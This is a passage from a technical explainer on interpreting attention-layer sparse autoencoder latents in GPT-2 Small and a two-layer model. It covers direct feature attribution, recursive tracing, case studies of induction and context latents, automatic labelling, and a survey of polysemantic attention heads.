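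In the text ending in "chalk", DFA by source position would still attribute most of the latent's activation to "board" and probably very little to the final "chalk", the only word that distinguishes this text from the other. A high DFA score at "board" is therefore evidence that the heads copied information from that token. To explain why the heads attended to "board", researchers need methods that break down the match between queries and keys.

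DFA also doesn't predict what would happen if a token were hidden from the heads. In the original example, deleting the column for source 2 leaves 0.5 from source 1 and a pre-activation of −0.5. If source 2 were hidden instead, the softmax would spread its weight over the other sources. Head 2's pattern would become two-thirds on source 1 and one-third on source 3, its contribution would be 0.67, and the pre-activation would be −0.33. The two results are close here, but they can be far apart when another source would take most of the hidden token's weight. For example, if a name appears twice earlier in a text and a head attends mostly to one mention, hiding that mention may move the attention to the other and hardly change the latent.

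### Thresholds and the choice of zero

Because of the ReLU, contributions don't reliably measure importance even when the attention pattern doesn't change. With the original pattern, removing source 2's contribution of 4.5 lowers the activation by only 4, because the activation can't go below zero. With the changed pattern, source 1 contributes 0.5 and source 2 contributes 1, and the activation after the bias is 0.5. Removing either source reduces the activation to zero, even though DFA attributes twice as much to source 2 as to source 1.

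TopK and JumpReLU SAEs add further complications. In a TopK SAE, a stronger latent can turn off the latent being analyzed without changing any number in its grid. In a JumpReLU SAE, a small contribution that takes the pre-activation over the threshold switches on the whole activation.

A less obvious problem is that a contribution's size depends on what counts as zero. Because a head's attention weights add up to 1, a constant component shared by all its value vectors adds the same amount to the latent regardless of the attention pattern, just as a bias does. DFA still divides this constant among the source positions in proportion to their attention weights.

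Head 2 in the worked example has dot products of (1, 2, 0), which average 1. We could add this average to the bias, which would change from −1 to 0, and use the remainders (0, 1, −1) for the head. The activation is still 4, but head 2's total falls from 1 to 0, source 1's total falls from 0.5 to 0, and source 3 contributes −0.25 instead of 0. Both versions of the sum are exact. The second measures how a source differs from the average source, which is often closer to what a researcher wants to know, but it requires choosing which positions to average over. Large contributions like source 2's still stand out after this kind of change, but small ones may disappear.

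### Tracing further back

DFA by source position traces a latent's activation to a source position, but earlier layers may have already moved information into the residual stream there from other positions. Kissane and colleagues' recursive DFA traces that information further back. It uses the attention-output SAEs for GPT-2 Small and SAEs that co-author Joseph Bloom trained on the model's residual stream. The procedure has six steps.

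1. Choose an attention latent that is active at a destination $t$, and take its pre-activation.
2. Split the pre-activation by source position with the attention patterns fixed, and choose a source $s$, usually one with a large contribution.
3. Use the residual-stream SAE to write the residual stream at $s$ as a sum of latents, a constant and a reconstruction error. Calculate how much each part contributes to the attention latent through the heads' value weights.
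4. Choose one of these residual-stream latents. Split its own pre-activation among everything that was added to the residual stream at $s$ up to that layer: the token embedding, the position embedding, and the outputs of all earlier attention layers and MLPs.
5. Choose one of the earlier attention layers, and use its SAE to split its output into attention latents, again with a constant and an error.
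6. Choose one of those latents, make $s$ the new destination, and go back to step 1.

In step 3, a residual-stream latent $r$ with activation $f_r$ and decoder direction $d_r$ contributes

$$f_r \sum_h \frac{A_h(t,s)}{\sigma_s}\,\big(w_{i,h} \cdot W_{V,h}\, d_r\big)$$

to attention latent $i$. The number $\sigma_s$ comes from LayerNorm, an operation that rescales the residual stream before each attention layer reads it. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, $\sigma_s$. The subtraction is linear, so the formula can absorb it into the value weights $W_{V,h}$. The division isn't, because the standard deviation depends on the whole vector. Recursive DFA treats $\sigma_s$ as a constant, in the same way as the attention pattern.

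This assumption hides one way components affect each other. Suppose that a residual-stream latent would contribute 6 before the division and that $\sigma_s$ is 2, so it contributes 3. If an earlier layer adds a large vector to the same position in a direction that the attention latent doesn't read, and $\sigma_s$ rises to 3, the residual-stream latent's contribution falls to 2. The added vector caused the fall, but its contribution in the breakdown is zero. The split in the worked example avoids this problem because it stops at the value vectors, which the model computes after LayerNorm.

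Kissane and colleagues released an interactive tool that carries out these steps on any text for GPT-2 Small. In one of their examples, "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She", a latent in layer 3 is active at "She". DFA by source position traces this activation to "anda", the second of the two tokens in "Amanda". Step 3 then identifies two residual-stream latents at that position, one that fires most strongly on names ending in "anda" and another that fires most strongly on "Amanda" in particular.

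The second split shows which information the heads moved from "anda", whereas DFA by source position shows only that they moved some. It does not show that the heads moved the fact that Amanda is a woman's name. Most names ending in "anda" are women's names, but the labels of the two latents come from the texts on which the latents fire most strongly, and neither label mentions gender.

### Routing "Dave" through "is"

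A longer trace starts from the text "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", where a natural next word is "he". The layer 10 attention latent that activates most strongly at the final token, "'t", gets these contributions from the ten positions.

| Start marker | So | Dave | is | a | really | good | friend | isn | 't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.27 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.52 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.31 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

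The largest contribution, 0.52, comes from "is", not "Dave". Its share depends on whether negative contributions are counted. All ten contributions sum to 0.56, and "is" accounts for 93% of that. The positive contributions alone sum to 0.94, and "is" accounts for 55% of that. The 55% figure is a better description here because "friend" also contributes 0.31, which the 93% figure would obscure.

The −0.27 from the start-of-text marker may not represent information. Attention heads in many models put much of their weight on the first token regardless of the text, and He and colleagues find the same pattern in some of their Lorsa heads. A contribution from such a position could act like an extra bias.

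Step 3 splits the 0.52 at "is" among the parts of the residual stream. The largest part, at 0.13, is the reconstruction error, which the SAE's latents don't capture. The most important latents contribute 0.07, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.05. Kissane and colleagues trace the one that contributes 0.06. In step 4, its largest inputs are the layer 5 MLP (3.14), the layer 2 attention output (2.61) and the layer 3 attention output (2.21).

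In step 5, the top latent in the layer 2 attention output fires on the token after "Dave". The texts that activate it most strongly mention people such as Dave Grohl and Dave Chappelle. It is active on about one in 20,000 tokens. Its weight-based attribution is spread over several heads, with shares of 18%, 17% and 14% for the top three. The trace therefore runs from "Dave" to "is" in layer 2, and from "is" to the end of the text in layer 10.

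The path makes sense, and DFA by source position would have missed it by stopping at "is", but it seems to be minor. The residual-stream latent on this path contributes 0.06, about a tenth of the 0.56 total, and the layer 2 attention output is its second-largest input. More than half of that layer's 2.61 comes from the constant and the reconstruction error rather than from any latent. The layer 10 heads also get 0.11 directly from the position of "Dave", nearly twice as much as from the whole branch that Kissane and colleagues followed. Other latents at "is" may also carry information about Dave, so the total contribution through "is" could be much larger than the contribution from this path.

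A trace covers less of the starting activation with each step. If a researcher follows a component that accounts for half of the total at each of four steps, the finished path covers about 6%. The researcher also has many choices at each step and is likely to prefer latents that make a good story.

Recursive DFA also takes the attention patterns as given at each attention layer it passes through. In the Dave example, it doesn't explain why the heads in layer 10 read from "is", or why those in layer 2 read from "Dave". Intervening on the model would better test whether the path matters. For instance, a researcher could set the layer 2 latent to zero at "is", rerun the later layers, and measure how much the layer 10 latent's activation falls.

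### Why the trace stops at MLPs

The largest input in step 4 was an MLP, and recursive DFA can't trace back through it, because the contributions of an MLP's inputs don't add up to its output.

A neuron that adds up its inputs, subtracts 3 and applies a ReLU outputs 1 when it receives two inputs of 2, but 0 when it receives only one of them. The separate effects of the two inputs add up to 0, so the output of 1 comes from their combination.

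One could make an MLP linear by fixing the ratio between each neuron's output and the input to its nonlinear function. In the example, the ratio is 1 and the breakdown is 2 + 2 − 3. This is exact for that text, but it doesn't show that the neuron is inactive unless both inputs are present. An MLP mainly combines inputs in ways that a linear map can't, so fixing the ratios would leave out most of what it does. Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out a nonlinear computation, but the rest of the calculation, which moves content from one position to another, is linear in the real model.

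As a result, recursive DFA works best when attention layers do most of the computation. An SAE trained on the MLP's output could be used to identify what the MLP wrote at "is", but not to trace it back to the MLP's input. Transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, partly solve this problem because the contributions to each of their latents add up before its ReLU. But the trace then runs through an approximation of the MLP, and the attention patterns along the way still have to be treated as fixed.

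## Case studies of latents that depend on the attended token

DFA gives a number for every head and source position, but a researcher still has to read texts on which a latent fires, guess the pattern and test the guess. Kissane and colleagues did this in detail for three latents in the last layer of GELU-2L, their two-layer model. They chose the three to illustrate groups of latents they kept finding, so we can't infer from these results how clean a typical latent is.

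### The "board" latent

The researchers guessed that this latent fires on a repeated token that was followed by "board" the first time it appeared. To test this on ordinary text, they wrote a simple program, called a proxy, that marks every position fitting that description. The proxy marked most positions where the latent fired strongly but missed many where it fired weakly. Over a million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activation and the proxy's yes-or-no mark was 0.50, which is modest even allowing for the mark's inability to reflect differences in activation strength.

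Kissane and colleagues offer three reasons for the exceptions. Some are loose cases of induction that the proxy was too strict to catch. The SAE has only about 16,000 latents, so it may represent a feature that has no latent of its own by weakly activating several others. Superposition would also add some interference. The researchers found loose cases by reading examples, but the other two reasons would apply to almost any noisy latent. A better defence is that most of the latent's total activation comes from positions the proxy marked, and strong activations change the model's predictions more than weak ones.

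In a million tokens, the proxy also marked 68 positions where the latent stayed off. The researchers read all 68 and concluded that "board" was clearly the wrong prediction there, often because the text contained a stronger case of induction for a different token. In one example, from computer code, "on" comes before "Board" once and before words such as "Challenge" and "Offer" on later lines.

The 68 misses are hard to interpret without the number of hits. They would be a low miss rate if the pattern occurred thousands of times and a high one if it occurred a hundred times. The people who made the guess also wrote the proxy and judged the misses. Their explanation changes the guess slightly, from "this token came before 'board'" to "this token came before 'board' and nothing else fits better". The change is reasonable because a head's attention weights add up to one, so a better match elsewhere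 in the text takes weight away from "board".

Two other descriptions would fit much of the same evidence. The latent might fire on induction in general, whatever token comes next. The researchers tested this by running the model on a repeated sequence of random tokens, and the latent fired only where "board" came next. Alternatively, it might fire whenever the model predicts "board", for any reason. The model assigns high probability to "board" after the text "In the classroom, the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", but the latent did not fire there. It did fire when the researchers mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence. These small tests are probably stronger evidence of the latent's meaning than the million tokens of ordinary text, where the competing descriptions mostly make the same predictions.

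The latent also affects predictions as its description suggests. Its decoder direction raises the logit of "board" more than any other token's. When the researchers set the latent to zero wherever it fired in 10 million tokens, 82% of the total increase in loss came from positions where "board" was the correct next token.

DFA attributes 94% of the variance in the latent's activation to head 1.6 (head 6 of layer 1), an induction head. In the breakdown by source position, "board" tokens explain most of the variance, and over 99.9% of it when the activation is above 5. As with DFA by head, these shares are calculated from squared contributions, which gives large contributions more weight. If "board" contributes 10 and a hundred other tokens contribute 0.03 each, "board" gets 99.9% of the squared total even though the others contribute 3 in total. The figure is good evidence that no other kind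 of token contributes much on its own.

None of this explains why the head read from "board". In a separate test, the team took a text on which the latent fired and changed an earlier "motherboard" to "chalkboard". The head could still copy "board", but the word before it no longer matched the current one. By patching activations between the two versions, they found that the latent needs the output of head 0.2, a previous-token head, as the standard account of induction predicts. The test used only one text, but it examines the match between the current word and the earlier one, which DFA leaves out.

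### A question starting with "Which" and a text about pets

Another latent is active inside questions that start with "Which" and raises the logits of question marks. Kissane and colleagues call it a local context latent because it's active for a short stretch with a clear end. Their proxy marks the ten tokens after "Which" and stops early at punctuation. Strong activations again match the proxy, and weak ones are noisier. The proxy wrongly excluded the medium-strength exceptions, which were all questions starting with a lower-case "which".

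Unlike the "board" latent, this one depends on several heads. Three heads each account for more than 10% of the variance, and all three mainly move information from "Which". When the variance is broken down by source position, "Which" tokens explain more than half of it across all activations and over 95% for activations above 2. In a text with two "Which" tokens, head 1.7 read mostly from the later one, while head 1.3 divided its attention about equally between them. The heads may be performing one function together or similar functions in parallel.

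Head 1.5 contributed an important share of the latent according to DFA, but not according to the weight-based attribution score. The researchers called this an anomaly that they didn't fully understand. A mismatch between the latent's encoder and decoder directions could cause the disagreement.

The word "Which" can explain why this latent starts firing, but not why it stops when the question ends. Later tokens can't affect earlier positions, so nothing changes at the position of "Which". Either the heads start reading from other positions, or a token near the end of the question contributes a negative amount. A label such as "in a question starting with 'Which'" covers both the start and the end of the firing without distinguishing their causes.

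The pets latent usually stays active for almost the whole text, with no clear end. It raises the logits of words such as "dog" and "canine". One head contributes most of the latent's activation by attending to earlier pet words, and above an activation of 2 these words account for over 90% of the variance by source position. Kissane and colleagues think a single head is well suited to tracking a topic, since it only has to attend to related words and copy their information to later positions.

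A simple calculation shows how this makes the latent insensitive to any one word. Suppose a text has $n$ pet words, each with weight $w$ before the softmax divides by the total, and that everything else in the text has a combined weight of $R$. If a pet word would contribute $c$ to the latent when it received all of the head's attention, and other words contribute nothing, the latent receives

$$c \cdot \frac{nw}{nw + R}.$$

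With $w = 1$ and $R = 4$, one pet word contributes $0.2c$, four contribute $0.5c$ and sixteen contribute $0.8c$. Removing the only pet word reduces the contribution to zero, while removing one of sixteen reduces it only from $0.80c$ to $0.79c$. As a text goes on without mentioning pets, $R$ grows and the latent's activation shrinks.

The proxy for this latent is the weakest of the three. It marks every token that comes after any word on a handwritten list of pet words, so a page about tax law that follows a single mention of a dog is marked the same way as a guide to training puppies. The comparison can show that strong activations occur after pet words, but it's a poor test of whether the latent tracks the topic of the text or just the presence of those words.

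### Hundreds of induction latents

Kissane and colleagues searched the same SAE for similar latents for tokens other than "board". They selected every latent with a weight-based attribution of at least 0.6 to head 1.6, which gave 586 candidates, about 5% of the latents that weren't dead.

They then tested each candidate by finding the token whose logit it raised most and taking 200 random texts containing that token. If the token is "dash", for example, the latent should stay off at the word before the first "dash" and fire at the same word when the pair occurs again. A candidate passed if it fired more than 60% of the times it should have. Of the 586 candidates, 450 (77%) passed. Only 3 of 500 controls did, all of them latents with less than 10% attribution to head 1.6.

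The gap between 77% and 0.6% is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't give a reliable count of induction latents. The researchers describe the method as crude and expect many false positives and false negatives. They didn't test latents with 10% to 60% attribution to head 1.6, and head 1.4 also shows some induction behaviour. A latent can also pass the test while missing up to 40% of the cases it should catch.

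An ablation gives some causal support. When the team replaced the output of head 1.6 with its average on 5,120 random texts, 443 of the 450 latents switched off. Since they had selected these latents for depending on the head, the result mainly confirms that the weight-based score identifies real dependence. Some of the other latents attributed to head 1.6 predict punctuation, underscores and variable names in code, so the head does more than induction.

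The same search worked in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, where the known induction head is 6.9. With a lower threshold of 50%, the team found 158 candidates, of which 117 passed the behavioural test, while none of the controls did. Kissane and colleagues point out that Xuyang Ge and colleagues independently found induction latents in 2024, which also supports the existence of the family.

If each of the 450 latents in this family stands for a different token, they cover less than 1% of the model's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A complete family would need around 50,000 latents, but the SAE has only 16,384 for everything the layer does. If duplicate-token, name and suppression latents also come one per token, the total would be several times higher. Kissane and colleagues conclude that larger models may need extremely wide SAEs.

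The SAE's format may partly explain why it needs so many induction latents. An induction head performs roughly the same operation for every token, which a program would express as one rule with a variable. An SAE has no variables, so it needs a separate latent for "board", "dash" and every other token common enough to be worth learning. The random-token test showed that this latent is specific to "board", but the model could still have one general mechanism for induction. If it does, the number of induction latents reflects the size of the vocabulary and the width of the SAE, not how many separate things the model has learned to do.

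### Families of latents in GPT-2 Small

In GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues found several families of latents that they hadn't seen in GELU-2L, although they didn't check every GELU-2L latent. They studied these families more briefly, using the texts that activated the latents most strongly, the logits, and DFA by source position. Four of the families correspond to types of attention head that other researchers had already described.

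| Family | Layer | When it fires or what it predicts | Main source in DFA | Main heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | fires on repeated tokens | the earlier occurrence of the same token | 3.0 |
| Successor | 9 | fires in series of numbers, dates or letters and predicts the next member | the previous member or members | 9.1 |
| Name mover | later layers | strongly predicts a particular name | earlier mentions of that name | 9.9, 9.6 |
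| Suppression | 10 | strongly lowers the logit of a token already in the text | earlier mentions of that token | 10.7 |

The heads in the last column were identified from the decoder weights, and they match those that earlier studies of GPT-2 Small found without SAEs. This agreement is encouraging because the SAE's training includes no information about what the heads do. However, the researchers knew what those studies had found, and families are easier to notice when they already have names.

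The successor latents show how DFA can correct a first impression of what a latent responds to. One latent in layer 9 raises the logit of "17" after a "16". Its strongest examples include numbered lists, where 17 does come next. They also include "Highway 16", a headline about suspects "aged 16 to 43" and the television programme *16 and Pregnant*. In these, DFA again points to "16", although the number is not part of a counting sequence. The researchers' short description, "16 came before, add 1", therefore fits better than "in a numbered list".

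In the fifth family, a latent in layer 9 predicts "half" in phrases such as "two and a half". To do this, the model has to combine the current words, "and a", with the fact that a number came before them. This surprised Kissane and colleagues, who would have expected an MLP to do it, because it requires two conditions to hold at once and an attention layer seems to do little more than copy.

But attention can also combine conditions, by matching queries with keys. If a head attends to numbers only when the current words are "and a", it would carry forward the information that a number is present only in those cases, and a latent on its output could predict "half" without relying on an MLP. The QK circuit would combine the conditions before the SAE receives its input. This possible explanation would need to be tested on the head itself.

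### What fixes a latent's meaning

One way to compare these latents is to ask what you would have to change in a text to switch each one off.

Changing the source token from "16" to "40" would stop the "16" latent from activating, even if the head attended to the same position with the same weight. Each name mover latent similarly depends on a particular name. In these cases, the content of the source token determines what the latent means, and DFA by source position shows most of what there is to know about it.

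Duplicate-token latents depend on whether the current word repeats an earlier one. Changing the current word so that it no longer matches should switch the latent off, even though all the earlier tokens stay the same. Some of these latents fire on many different repeated words, so no particular source word can define them. DFA still correctly highlights the earlier occurrence, but a reader has to compare it with the current word to see why it matters.

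The pets latent depends on several source tokens together. Changing one word has little effect if there are many others, but changing most of them turns the latent off, so a single highlighted token is a poor guide to what activates it.

These latents don't sort neatly into categories. The "Which" latent starts firing because of the content of one source token, but when it stops depends on where the question ends. The "board" latent depends on both content and a relation, because the source token must be "board" and the word before it must match the current word. When there is such a match, a latent in the induction family fires, and the content of the source token determines which one.

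The relation affects how strongly head 1.6 reads from "board" but hardly changes what the head copies, so "head 1.6 is reading from 'board'" would be a more literal label for the latent than "'board' is next by induction". The two labels apply to the same texts as long as the head reads from "board" only when there is a match. If the head read from "board" for another reason, the latent would presumably fire then too, which may explain some of its weaker activations.

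### Describing latents with rules instead of examples

All of these studies start from texts on which the latent fires, so they can't show what would have stopped it from firing. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to fill this gap for GPT-2 Small in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. Their work is also the closest thing to an outside check on the 2024 studies, because they used much the same training recipe. The main difference is that they trained a separate SAE, with 2,048 latents, on each head's output. Their texts were 64 tokens long.

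Their simplest rule has the form "[source] … [current] → latent", as in "If … then". To find such rules, they describe the input to the attention layer with latents from a residual-stream SAE. For a latent with encoder direction $w_i$, they compute two scores,

$$\text{value score}(k) = w_i \cdot W_V d_k, \qquad \text{attention score}(q,k) = (W_Q d_q) \cdot (W_K d_k),$$

where $k$ is an input latent at the source and $q$ is one at the destination. The value score measures how much the source would activate the attention latent if the head read from it. The attention score measures how strongly the current token makes the head read from that source. A pair with two high scores is a candidate rule.

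The residual-stream SAE has 24,576 latents, so there are about 600 million possible pairs of a source latent and a current-token latent. Friedman and colleagues keep the 100 sources with the highest value scores and the 100 best current-token latents for each, then rank the resulting 10,000 pairs. One latent in the first layer can be described with little more than a single rule, "If … then". Another fires on words such as "cruise" when "vehicle" or "truck" came earlier, and describing it takes a longer list of rules. The researchers report that around 100 rules describe a majority of latents well, though the descriptions are worse in higher layers.

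Their test is lenient because it checks only whether a latent is on or off, and compares the texts on which the latent fires most strongly with random texts on which it doesn't fire. A random text will rarely contain "If" and "then" in a pattern that would make the rule wrongly predict firing. The researchers acknowledge that the test can therefore easily miss rules that fire too often. The 2024 proxies were tested more strictly in this respect because the team ran them over all the text in a sample, including near misses.

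Some tokens, called distractors, can stop a latent from firing by taking attention away from the token that activates it. One latent in the first layer fires on "com" at the end of a web address because of the "://" near the start, but it does not fire if the address contains "twitter". "Twitter" has a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 against 0.079) and a value score slightly below zero (−0.007, against 0.119 for "://"). Its direct contribution to the latent is therefore close to zero, and it suppresses the latent mainly by reducing attention to "://". Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule. They found at least one possible distractor for more than a quarter of the latents in the first layer, and distractors were more common in higher layers.

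Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a rule also contained its distractor, and the latent was weaker in those texts on average. To test whether the distractor caused this, the researchers added copies of a distracting word to the start of other texts. Each extra copy lowered the activation further. Adding words also moves the rest of the text to later positions, which could explain part of the drop, but the result is consistent with the scores.

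A dashboard of top examples would not show any of this. Someone looking at twenty web addresses on which the latent fires would label it "end of a web address" and have no reason to think of Twitter. The 68 misses of the "board" latent look like the same effect, with a better match drawing attention away from "board". The 2024 researchers found these misses only because they used a proxy to search for places where the latent should have fired but didn't.

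Friedman and colleagues also found a latent in head 10 of the first layer that tends to fire more strongly when "games" appears several times. This matches the pets calculation for a pool, in which each extra word increases the words' combined share of the head's attention.

However, their rules have trouble with induction. The researchers assume that the same property of the source token attracts the head's attention and activates the latent. With the "board" latent, the head attends to "board" because of the word before it, but the latent activates because the attended word is "board". They mention the general problem using a latent that depends on whether the previous token is an adjective, where the head attends by position but moves information about meaning. A rule for "board" would need to include two properties at the source and allow the current word to vary.

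### Automatic labels that mention the source

SAEs have too many latents for people to inspect, so researchers often ask a language model to write the labels. The usual method shows the labelling model some texts with the latent's activation next to each token. These activations show the destination tokens where the latent is active, but not which tokens were attended to. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts trained SAEs and pages for inspecting their latents, has a version of this method called *oai_token-act-pair*, adapted from an OpenAI method for labelling neurons. The site includes latents from the 2024 attention study.

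Neuronpedia shows two labels from this method for one of that study's layer 3 latents. GPT-3.5 Turbo described the latent as links to URLs and other internet references, and GPT-4o mini described it as references to financial reports and statistics. Neither label mentions a source token. When a latent depends on something earlier in the text, two labellers shown only where it fires may easily pick out different accidental features of the examples.

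Neuronpedia's *oai_attention-head* labeller, which OpenAI wrote for its Transformer Debugger, produces labels of the form "attends to X from Y", where X is the source and Y is the destination. For a layer 0 latent from the 2024 study, it gives "Carolina" as the source and later numbers or rankings as the destination. The accompanying text is a sports table with the entry "East Carolina 6-1". For a latent in a Gemma Scope SAE, Neuronpedia shows a label with "Sprite" as the source and related programming terms as the destination. These labels contain information that a list of activating tokens would leave out.

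Many other labels are much less useful. A Neuronpedia label for a layer 10 latent of Gemma 2 2B describes the source only as "specific tokens" and the destination as phrases that introduce definitions or explanations. Another Neuronpedia label combines repeated uses of "additional" with tokens related to "rotate". It may accurately describe a latent with two unrelated triggers, or the labeller may have failed to find a pattern.

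The format can also suggest attention where there is none to describe. People have run the same labeller on latents from Gemma-2B's residual stream, which don't belong to any one attention layer, and it still produced descriptions of which tokens attend to which. Several of the labels on Neuronpedia have the start-of-text token attending to names or list items, which is impossible because the model's heads can't read from later positions. So a label that names a source isn't enough by itself to show that the latent depends on that source.

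*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) labels attention heads automatically without using SAEs. It splits a head's query and key weights into separate directions and labels each side. One pair of directions in a layer 11 head responds to holiday words such as "pumpkin" at the destination and to words for seasonal events, such as "Halloween", at the source. Other directions in the same head relate to position. Because the method starts from the queries and keys, its labels describe what makes the head attend, whereas a label for an output latent gives only indirect evidence of this.

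HeadVis, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, is a tool for inspecting attention heads. It combines attention patterns with the contributions of SAE latents through the QK and OV circuits. Its developers warn that a head can look quite different on broad data than on a specific dataset. The same caution applies to latents, because the "Which" and pets studies depended on lists and patterns the researchers wrote for particular kinds of text.

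A label that names both the attended token and the current token is easier to test. If the "Carolina" label is right, replacing "Carolina" with a word unrelated to places should lower the latent's activation, even though the current token is the same. Keeping "Carolina" and replacing the number after it with ordinary prose should also lower the activation. If a label passes only the first test, it is probably right about what the head moves, but the part about when the head moves it is only a guess.

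## A survey of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small

The case studies start from a latent and trace it back to the heads that contribute to it. Kissane and colleagues also worked in the other direction. For every head in GPT-2 Small, they checked whether the latents it writes have anything in common. If they do, the head may have a single function; otherwise, it probably has several.

### From early to late layers

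For each of the 144 heads, the team ranked the latents in the head's layer by weight-based attribution (the head's share of the decoder direction) and kept the top ten. Robert Krzyzanowski, a co-author, then looked for a shared theme among each head's ten latents, using the same kind of page that the team used to rate latents.

| Head | Theme among its top latents |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | the token "of" (the top six) |
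| 0.5 | repeated tokens (nine of ten) |
| 4.11 | the previous token (all ten) |
| 6.7 | local context, such as payment or vegetation |
| 8.1 | copying prepositions from earlier in the text |
| 9.2 | concepts such as feminism, safety or a fatal diagnosis |
| 10.5 | counterfactuals and tense, such as "if" and "would have" |
| 11.3 | context from far back in the text |

In layers 0 to 3, most latents respond to a single token or a pair of neighbouring tokens. From layer 4 they become more abstract, first covering families of related verbs and later phrases about reasoning, time and distance. Layer 9 has some of the most complex themes, and layer 11 mostly returns to grammatical adjustments and common word pairs. Simple latents also appear in the later layers, so this trend describes only what is distinctive about each layer.

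The trend is one reader's impression, since nobody measured abstraction. The return to syntax in layer 11 is the least certain part, because most of the latents in that layer's SAE are dead and might have represented other kinds of features had they been active.

Krzyzanowski found most heads in layers 5 and 6 hard to interpret, apart from the induction heads. Yet the team rated about four in five of the latents it randomly sampled from these two layers as interpretable. A latent can evidently have a clear meaning even when the head that writes it has no obvious theme.

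### Counting heads with more than one role

| Judgement on the top ten latents | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Polysemantic | 118 | 81.9% |

The paper reports that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic. That figure includes every head outside the first row, which is 130 of 144, or 90.3%. If the eight heads with minor exceptions count as monosemantic, the figure falls to 122 heads, or 84.7%.

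Reclassifying even one head would take the share of polysemantic heads below 90%, and Kissane and colleagues name a candidate, head 5.10. All ten of its latents track the context of a text and raise the logits of related tokens. Krzyzanowski labelled the head polysemantic because some of the contexts are unrelated, but the paper says it could also be a general "context" head. That label would leave 129 polysemantic heads, or 89.6%. The claim that most heads have several roles doesn't depend on these labelling choices.

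The paper calls 90% a lower bound on the share of polysemantic heads, because one unrelated latent is enough to show that a head has a second role, while ten related latents are only weak evidence that it has no other. But the true share could be lower, since the SAE may have learned a misleading latent, or a theme may be too abstract for the annotator to recognise in ten examples. The paper acknowledges both possibilities, and either error would make a head look more polysemantic than it is.

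In the paper that introduced Lorsa, He et al. later described the survey as reporting failed attempts to interpret more than 90% of the heads. This is a stronger claim than saying the heads are polysemantic, because a head with two clear roles is polysemantic but has been successfully interpreted. The four heads in the third row are of this kind, and they are included in the 90%.

### Two jobs for head 10.2

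The survey could be wrong about heads if the SAEs misrepresent the model, so the team tested one polysemantic head, 10.2, without an SAE. The head's top latents suggested that it both copies digits from earlier in the text, such as the 8 in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8", and predicts the string of letters and digits that comes after "pic.twitter.com/" in a web address.

The researchers wrote a set of artificial texts for each job, ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time, and measured how much the model's loss increased. On both sets, ablating head 10.2 increased the loss the most.

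This is good evidence that the head matters for both tasks, but it doesn't fully establish that the head has two separate roles, because ablating a head with a large output might hurt almost any task. A third task on which removing 10.2 made little difference would help to rule that out. The test also covers only one head out of 130, chosen because its latents suggested two jobs that are easy to test. Head 10.7, the copy suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied, is in the same layer and is a useful contrast.

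### Two induction heads in layer 5

Language models often have several induction heads, and it wasn't clear why. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5, and their top latents suggested that the two heads differ.

The top latents for head 5.1 fired when at least the last two tokens had appeared together earlier in the text, which Kissane and colleagues call long-prefix induction. For example, if a text mentions "New York City" and later says "New York", both tokens before "City" match. Head 5.5 mostly performs short-prefix induction, for which one matching token is enough, as when the text later says "in York" instead.

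They confirmed this without SAEs, using the induction score, a head's average attention to the token that induction would predict next. On sequences of random tokens, head 5.1 scored less than 0.3 when one token matched and more than 0.7 when the match was longer. Head 5.5 already scored 0.7 with a single match.

The researchers then took real texts with a long match and replaced one token so that only one token still matched, as if "New York" had become "in York". Head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, so it essentially stopped performing induction, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. This is stronger evidence than the results on random sequences, because the texts are ordinary and only one token changes.

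Two further checks support this. Head 5.1's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token rises sharply with the length of the match, while head 5.5's stays roughly constant. In a random sample of ordinary text, attention weights above 0.3 usually reflected long-prefix induction in head 5.1 and one-token matches in head 5.5.

Both heads copy the same word, so DFA by source position would highlight "City" for either of them. They differ in routing (what has to match before the head reads from "City"). The team noticed this by comparing the tokens before the position where a latent fired with the tokens before its top source. The output latents did contain a clue about the matching condition, but finding it required looking at the words around the source as well as the source itself.

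This explains one pair of induction heads, but not why models in general have so many. Kissane and colleagues note that earlier researchers found long-prefix induction in both induction heads of a small two-layer model, so the division of labour isn't universal. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) describes heads that give more weight to longer repeats, and that select among earlier occurrences by content when there is no repeat to follow. A single head's attention may therefore increase gradually with prefix length. The study didn't ablate any of these heads, so its evidence covers where they attend but not how they affect predictions.

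Induction heads can also differ in how exact the match has to be. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches rhymes. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", and its output promotes a line break. The induction score counts only exact repeats, so it misses cases like this.

### What ten latents can miss

Most of the GPT-2 Small SAEs average about 2,000 latents per head, so ten latents are about half a percent of a head's total. If a tenth of a head's latents belonged to a second role, a random sample of ten would have a 35% chance of missing that role. The ten were chosen by ranking, which could make a miss more likely if latents for one role consistently depend more on a single head than latents for another.

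The ranking is also imperfect. DFA by head might give a better one, but it takes much more computation. The team compared the two rankings for some heads and found that they mostly agreed, with exceptions such as head 8.5. They recommend DFA to anyone who repeats the survey.

There was no second annotator, so we don't know how often another person would have grouped the same latents. Krzyzanowski mostly didn't know in advance which heads other researchers had studied, which makes the matches with known heads more convincing. For example, he identified head 3.0, a known duplicate-token head, from eight of its ten latents. But these matches don't show whether he was right about the heads nobody had studied.

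The method also favours latents that belong to one head. A latent shared equally by three heads scores at most 33% for each, so it ranks below any latent that belongs mostly to one of them. In GELU-2L, the latent for questions starting with "Which" draws on several heads. The survey therefore describes what heads write largely on their own and can't detect a unit of computation that several heads share.

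### Surveys of larger models

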